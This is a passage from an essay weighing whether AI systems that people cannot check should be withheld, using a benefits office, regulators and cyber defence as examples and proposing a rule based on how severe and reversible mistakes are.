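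Unaided people also make mistakes. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. An automated reviewer has also outperformed people who approve requests out of habit. If caseworkers alone would get 2% of claims wrong, withholding software that gets 1% wrong would double the number of mistakes.

Naito replies that the number of serious failures matters, not the rate. If AI triples the applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%. This is a good reply where AI creates the extra work, but not for the benefits office, whose claimants would have applied anyway.

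Better AI can also make it more expensive to keep people alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists limiting or delaying adoption as one response. An organisation could also rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The less reliable system could leave fewer mistakes uncorrected if reviewers caught enough of its mistakes.

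A developer that pauses alone may fall behind those that don't, and if rivals agree to pause together, the authorities may treat them as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring developers to pause could solve both problems within one country, though it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. A public benefits office has no competitors, so it can't give the risk of falling behind as a reason to keep running a system nobody can check.

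Cyber defence can't run at human speed. If a defender took six minutes to approve each response, agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face could exchange 60 messages in the meantime. Withholding defensive software until people could check everything it does would help the attacker.

### Reversibility and severity

These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every use. A narrower rule could depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it in time:

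| If nobody can check beforehand | Someone can undo the mistake in time | Nobody can undo the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Run the system and check a sample | Run it within fixed limits and compensate people |
| **Severe harm** | Run it only if someone will find and correct mistakes before they do damage | Withhold it, unless waiting would do more harm |

Under this rule, defensive software could cut off a suspicious connection at once, because a person can restore it later, but it would need approval to wipe a server. Losing access to a hospital's patient records for even an hour might cause severe harm, so the permission should also depend on which machine is involved.

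The benefits office has enough staff to check the 400 daily refusals that might lead to eviction, so it could hold back only those, and nobody else would have to wait. If it held back all 8,000 refusals, 6,600 people a day would join the queue.

A mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it. A claimant who doesn't know that the software misread her payslip won't ask for a correction, however easily the office could make one. Minor mistakes can also add up. Underpaying 40,000 people by €5 each would cost them €200,000 in total. Before the office treats a kind of decision as reversible, it should have to show that it finds and fixes mistakes soon enough. It could test this by planting mistakes and timing the corrections.

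The exception for cases where waiting would do more harm needs evidence too, because any operator can claim it. A network defender can produce records of attacks that moved faster than its staff could respond. A developer who says a rival will go ahead anyway is making a prediction, which a regulator would find much harder to test.
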